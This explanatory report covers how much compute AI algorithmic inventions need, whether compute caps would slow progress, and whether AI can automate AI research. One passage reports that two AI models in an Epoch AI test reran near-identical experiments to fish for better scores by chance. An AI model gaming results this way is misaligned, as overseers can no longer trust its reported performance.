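Sparse attention limits each token to attending to only some earlier tokens, and multi-query attention shares one set of keys and values among all heads. Rotary embeddings rotate queries and keys so that their dot product depends on the distance between tokens.

The experiments only weakly support the classification. They leave out the Transformer and mixture-of-experts layers, which have the largest estimated gains. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, so a developer relying on the smaller model would have overestimated the gain for the larger one. The results are also inconsistent. At 110 million parameters, the sparse-attention and multi-query-attention models both reached a lower loss than the baseline, so their gains should be at least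 1 by the study's definition, but they are reported as 0.96 and 0.93.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, team member Josephson (2025) draws a stronger conclusion than the study does. Josephson credits compute-dependent inventions with perhaps 99% of the historical gain and argues that they needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The study defines such inventions only by where their benefits appear, and the team notes that researchers may first identify them in small experiments. The Transformer is an example.

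### What published inventions cost to develop

Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining inventions that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the compute behind the experiments in the original paper and the peak speed of the hardware. Six examples show the range:

| Invention | Purpose | Experiments (FLOPs) | Hardware (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
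| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Model architecture | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW, 2018 | Training algorithm | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | – |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | Simpler normalisation | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, 2020 | Divides training memory among chips | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Faster attention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

A quarter of the inventions took a negligible number of operations, usually because they compute the same result more efficiently and need no long training run to show that they work. Some of these still need many chips, as ZeRO did. Among the other three quarters, the compute per invention grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that growth continued, the median compute per invention would reach 10²⁴ FLOPs in 2028, 25,000 times what the Transformer took.

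The trend reflects the compute researchers used, which may be far more than they needed. In other ways the figures are too low, because they omit unpublished failed experiments, inventions that closed labs kept secret, the earlier work each invention built on, and later tests at larger scale. The later tests matter most for the Transformer. Finding the design took tens of quintillions of operations, but OpenAI needed runs thousands of times larger to learn how useful it was.

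### What small runs can and can't reveal

Useful inventions still come from very small experiments. Muon, a widely used training algorithm, came from the NanoGPT speedrun, where it cut training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. For a study of the speedrun published in July 2026, METR interviewed two of its most productive contributors, who had set about 25 records between them. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, mostly on a single H100 or a cloud notebook. One of them said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

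However, a contest of this kind can only identify inventions that help at the small scale it tests. To find those that help only at larger scales, researchers can compare how quickly designs improve as compute increases. A design that does worse in small runs but improves faster will eventually overtake the other if both trends continue.

How small the runs can be depends on how much the scaling exponents differ. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the exponents for the LSTM and the Transformer differ by 0.026, so the ratio of their reducible losses changes by about 6% with every tenfold increase in compute. The team detected this difference in three days on eight older chips, a machine the same size as the one used for the 2017 paper. The exponents for xLSTM and the Transformer differ by only about 0.003, so the ratio changes by 0.7% per tenfold increase. At a loss of 3, that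 is a change of 0.02, which noise can easily hide. Yet over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, such a difference in exponents would cut a gain in half.

Even a well-measured slope can mislead in several situations:

- **The best settings change with size.** The 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and data did no harm at 10¹⁹ FLOPs but was very wasteful at GPT-3's budget.
- **Large runs have problems that small ones lack,** such as unstable training or heavy traffic between chips. One of only two modifications that reliably helped at 1.2 billion parameters in the 2026 tests failed to train at 3 billion.
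- **The benefit reverses.** Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that filtering the training text helps at small budgets, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.
- **Nothing happens below a threshold.** Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful answers, so a model too weak to succeed at all gives researchers no curve to extrapolate.

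Tom Davidson, who also worked on the compute-equivalent gain, has made a general argument for small experiments. As Josephson summarises it, researchers can extrapolate from them, and algorithmic progress has not slowed even though there are fewer runs at truly frontier scale. Josephson replies that leading labs now call an experiment small when it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Both points fit the Transformer's history. A difference in slope as large as the Transformer's shows up in small runs, but its value at a hundred thousand times the compute remains a guess until someone does the larger run.

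### Would limits on chips slow algorithmic progress?

Governments can restrict exports of AI chips, and some researchers propose capping how much compute anyone may use. These limits directly restrict model size, but whether they also slow the invention of better algorithms depends on how much compute that invention takes.

Barnett examined how many of the 36 inventions could have been developed under various compute caps. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half. The Transformer's development would have fit easily within both limits. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. Researchers under a cap would also use compute more sparingly, so more inventions would fit within it. But if the compute needed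 to develop inventions keeps rising, a fixed cap would rule out more of them each year.

Sanderson and colleagues expect chip controls to matter somewhat more, because the largest gains they list are compute-dependent. They cite DeepSeek as evidence both for and against this. Despite US restrictions on the chips it could buy, the company trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million. But DeepSeek's chief executive has said that its problem is the chip bans, not money. Sanderson and colleagues also point out that labs with more compute can search more widely for inventions that work at every scale.

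Barnett counts inventions, which gives a small improvement to normalisation the same weight as the Transformer. The count also ignores that a compute cap limits how much a developer gains from an invention. A developer held to 10¹⁸ FLOPs could discover the Transformer but would get only the gain it provides at that scale.

One of the two policy conclusions Forethought draws from this concerns treaties that cap the largest training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a limit of 10²⁴ FLOPs and assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, better algorithms would soon undermine the cap, so the proposal would also restrict research. If much of the measured progress came from growing compute budgets, algorithms would improve more slowly under a cap, and the case for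 restricting research would be weaker.

Forethought also doubts that anyone could suppress scale-dependent inventions while letting compute grow, since more compute makes them more obvious. *AI 2040* proposes holding algorithms back while raising the largest runs from 10²⁶ FLOPs to 10³² by 2035. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would have a noticeable advantage over an LSTM, perhaps a factor of 100 instead of 1,000.

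### Could AI research speed up with fixed compute?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, the better algorithms produce more capable or cheaper AI researchers, and progress accelerates without additional chips. A simple model shows what it would require. Suppose software efficiency A grows in proportion to E^r, where E is all the research effort so far. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling A allows twice as much AI research, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A. Each doubling of A then takes

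2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.4, a value chosen for illustration, each doubling takes 18% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. With r = 0.7, each takes 35% longer, and progress slows down.

Researchers estimate r from past algorithmic progress, which happened while compute was growing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that inventions that depend on scale are a more serious problem than shortages of training data. If algorithms would progress only half as fast with training compute held constant, r would be half as large, which the paper says could "very plausibly block" the explosion.

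Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms suggest that a halving is about right. Forethought calculates from the first version of the Gundlach study that efficiency doubled every 7 months as budgets grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Little of the progress at constant compute remains without the Transformer, which brought an estimated 91-fold gain at 2017 budgets. The table compares this with other evidence on progress at small scales, using doubling times calculated from the reported gains.

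| Evidence | Scale | Period | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach study, first version | 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 2017 to 2025 | 155 | 13 months |
| The same, without the Transformer | 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 2017 to 2025 | about 1.7 | about 10 years |
| Patel and Han, model recipes only | 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 2019 to 2025 | 3.7 | about 3 years |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Under 3 minutes on eight H100s | January 2025 to April 2026 | 2.3 | about 1 year |

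The speedrun figure shows fast progress partly because it measures time, so it includes gains from tuning for one type of chip, and partly because contributors optimise for a single target. The other figures don't account for data. The rate of progress at fixed compute is therefore very uncertain, which makes the value of r very uncertain too.

Forethought also gives a reason scale-dependence could make an explosion more likely. If each increase in compute makes a new set of inventions worthwhile, developers may have barely explored those available at today's budgets. An explosion that starts after budgets reach 10³² FLOPs could then draw on inventions that don't help at 10²⁷.

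Those who expect rapid progress can also reply that a fixed amount of compute may be enormous. With 10²⁶ FLOPs, roughly the upper limit for most of the Claude models released in 2026, a lab could repeat the entire 2017 Transformer project 2.5 million times. It could instead run 10,000 experiments at 10²² FLOPs each, a scale far beyond the 2017 experiments, which would put advances that show their value at that scale within reach. Compute would mainly limit the search for advances that show their value only close to the scale of the lab's largest runs.

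Anthropic provides the best evidence that AI is already speeding up research at a leading lab. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as in the period up to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI and rules out extra compute as the cause. METR also observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, so these findings don't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

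OpenAI's researchers value both AI and compute highly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when they were asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that compute could become a tighter constraint as AI removes others.

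### Can AI systems find such advances yet?

In tests so far, AI systems have mostly improved existing methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether AI could match a recent human invention it had never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a post-training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and asked them to beat a strong baseline without internet access.

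On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still failed to match it, so implementing the idea was a problem as well as coming up with it.

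Lack of compute was not the main obstacle. At 40% utilisation, 3,000 H100-hours would provide about 100 times the compute of the 2017 Transformer experiments. But the test covers only one invention, which applies after pretraining, so it provides little evidence about finding a new architecture.

METR's speedrun study compares AI with people by cost. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which a human researcher would achieve more than the AI for the same money. METR estimated from interviews that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then had six AI models start from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computing and model use.

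Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models produced no speedup that held up in repeated testing. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300 and depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. For Opus 4.8, the horizon is $120 if a 1% speedup costs $1,000 and $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The contest's maintainer judged most of the AI's changes usable but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, although METR thinks its setup wasted many of those experiments.

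Newer models have done better, but the same pattern holds. Prime Intellect ran Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models on a similar contest for training algorithms. The models differed greatly, but none produced a fundamentally new method. Hugging Face gave an agent 11,000 H100-hours to choose the training data for a 2-billion-parameter model of images and text. The agent raised the average score from 58.8% to 62.8%, beating a mixture that people had developed with over 200,000 H100-hours. The result is substantial, but the agent had a fixed model, a clear score to maximise and a strong human baseline to start from.

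METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found no clear acceleration in public records of algorithmic efficiency for seven problems, including NanoGPT, though mathematics and the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up noticeably. Public records could miss progress inside the labs, where AI may already contribute more. The main ideas behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But OpenAI's pretraining researchers developed some ideas together with the company's coding agent, and one researcher said the agent had suggested important ones.

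In OpenAI's November 2026 post on pretraining losses, Jakub Pachocki writes that a rapid series of fundamental pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. Pachocki draws an analogy with mathematics. OpenAI had posed open problems to its models for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began to appear one after another once it switched to a better pretrained model. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but points to its long history of simple insights that people missed for years.

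The Transformer fits that description well. Attention without recurrence had been published a year before the 2017 paper, and testing the full design took eight chips. If many such insights remain, better ideas could bring rapid progress with the compute that labs already have. The analogy is weaker for advances that help only at scale. A computer can check a proof with little compute, but an AI system that proposes a new architecture still needs training runs to show that it works, and large ones to measure how much it helps.
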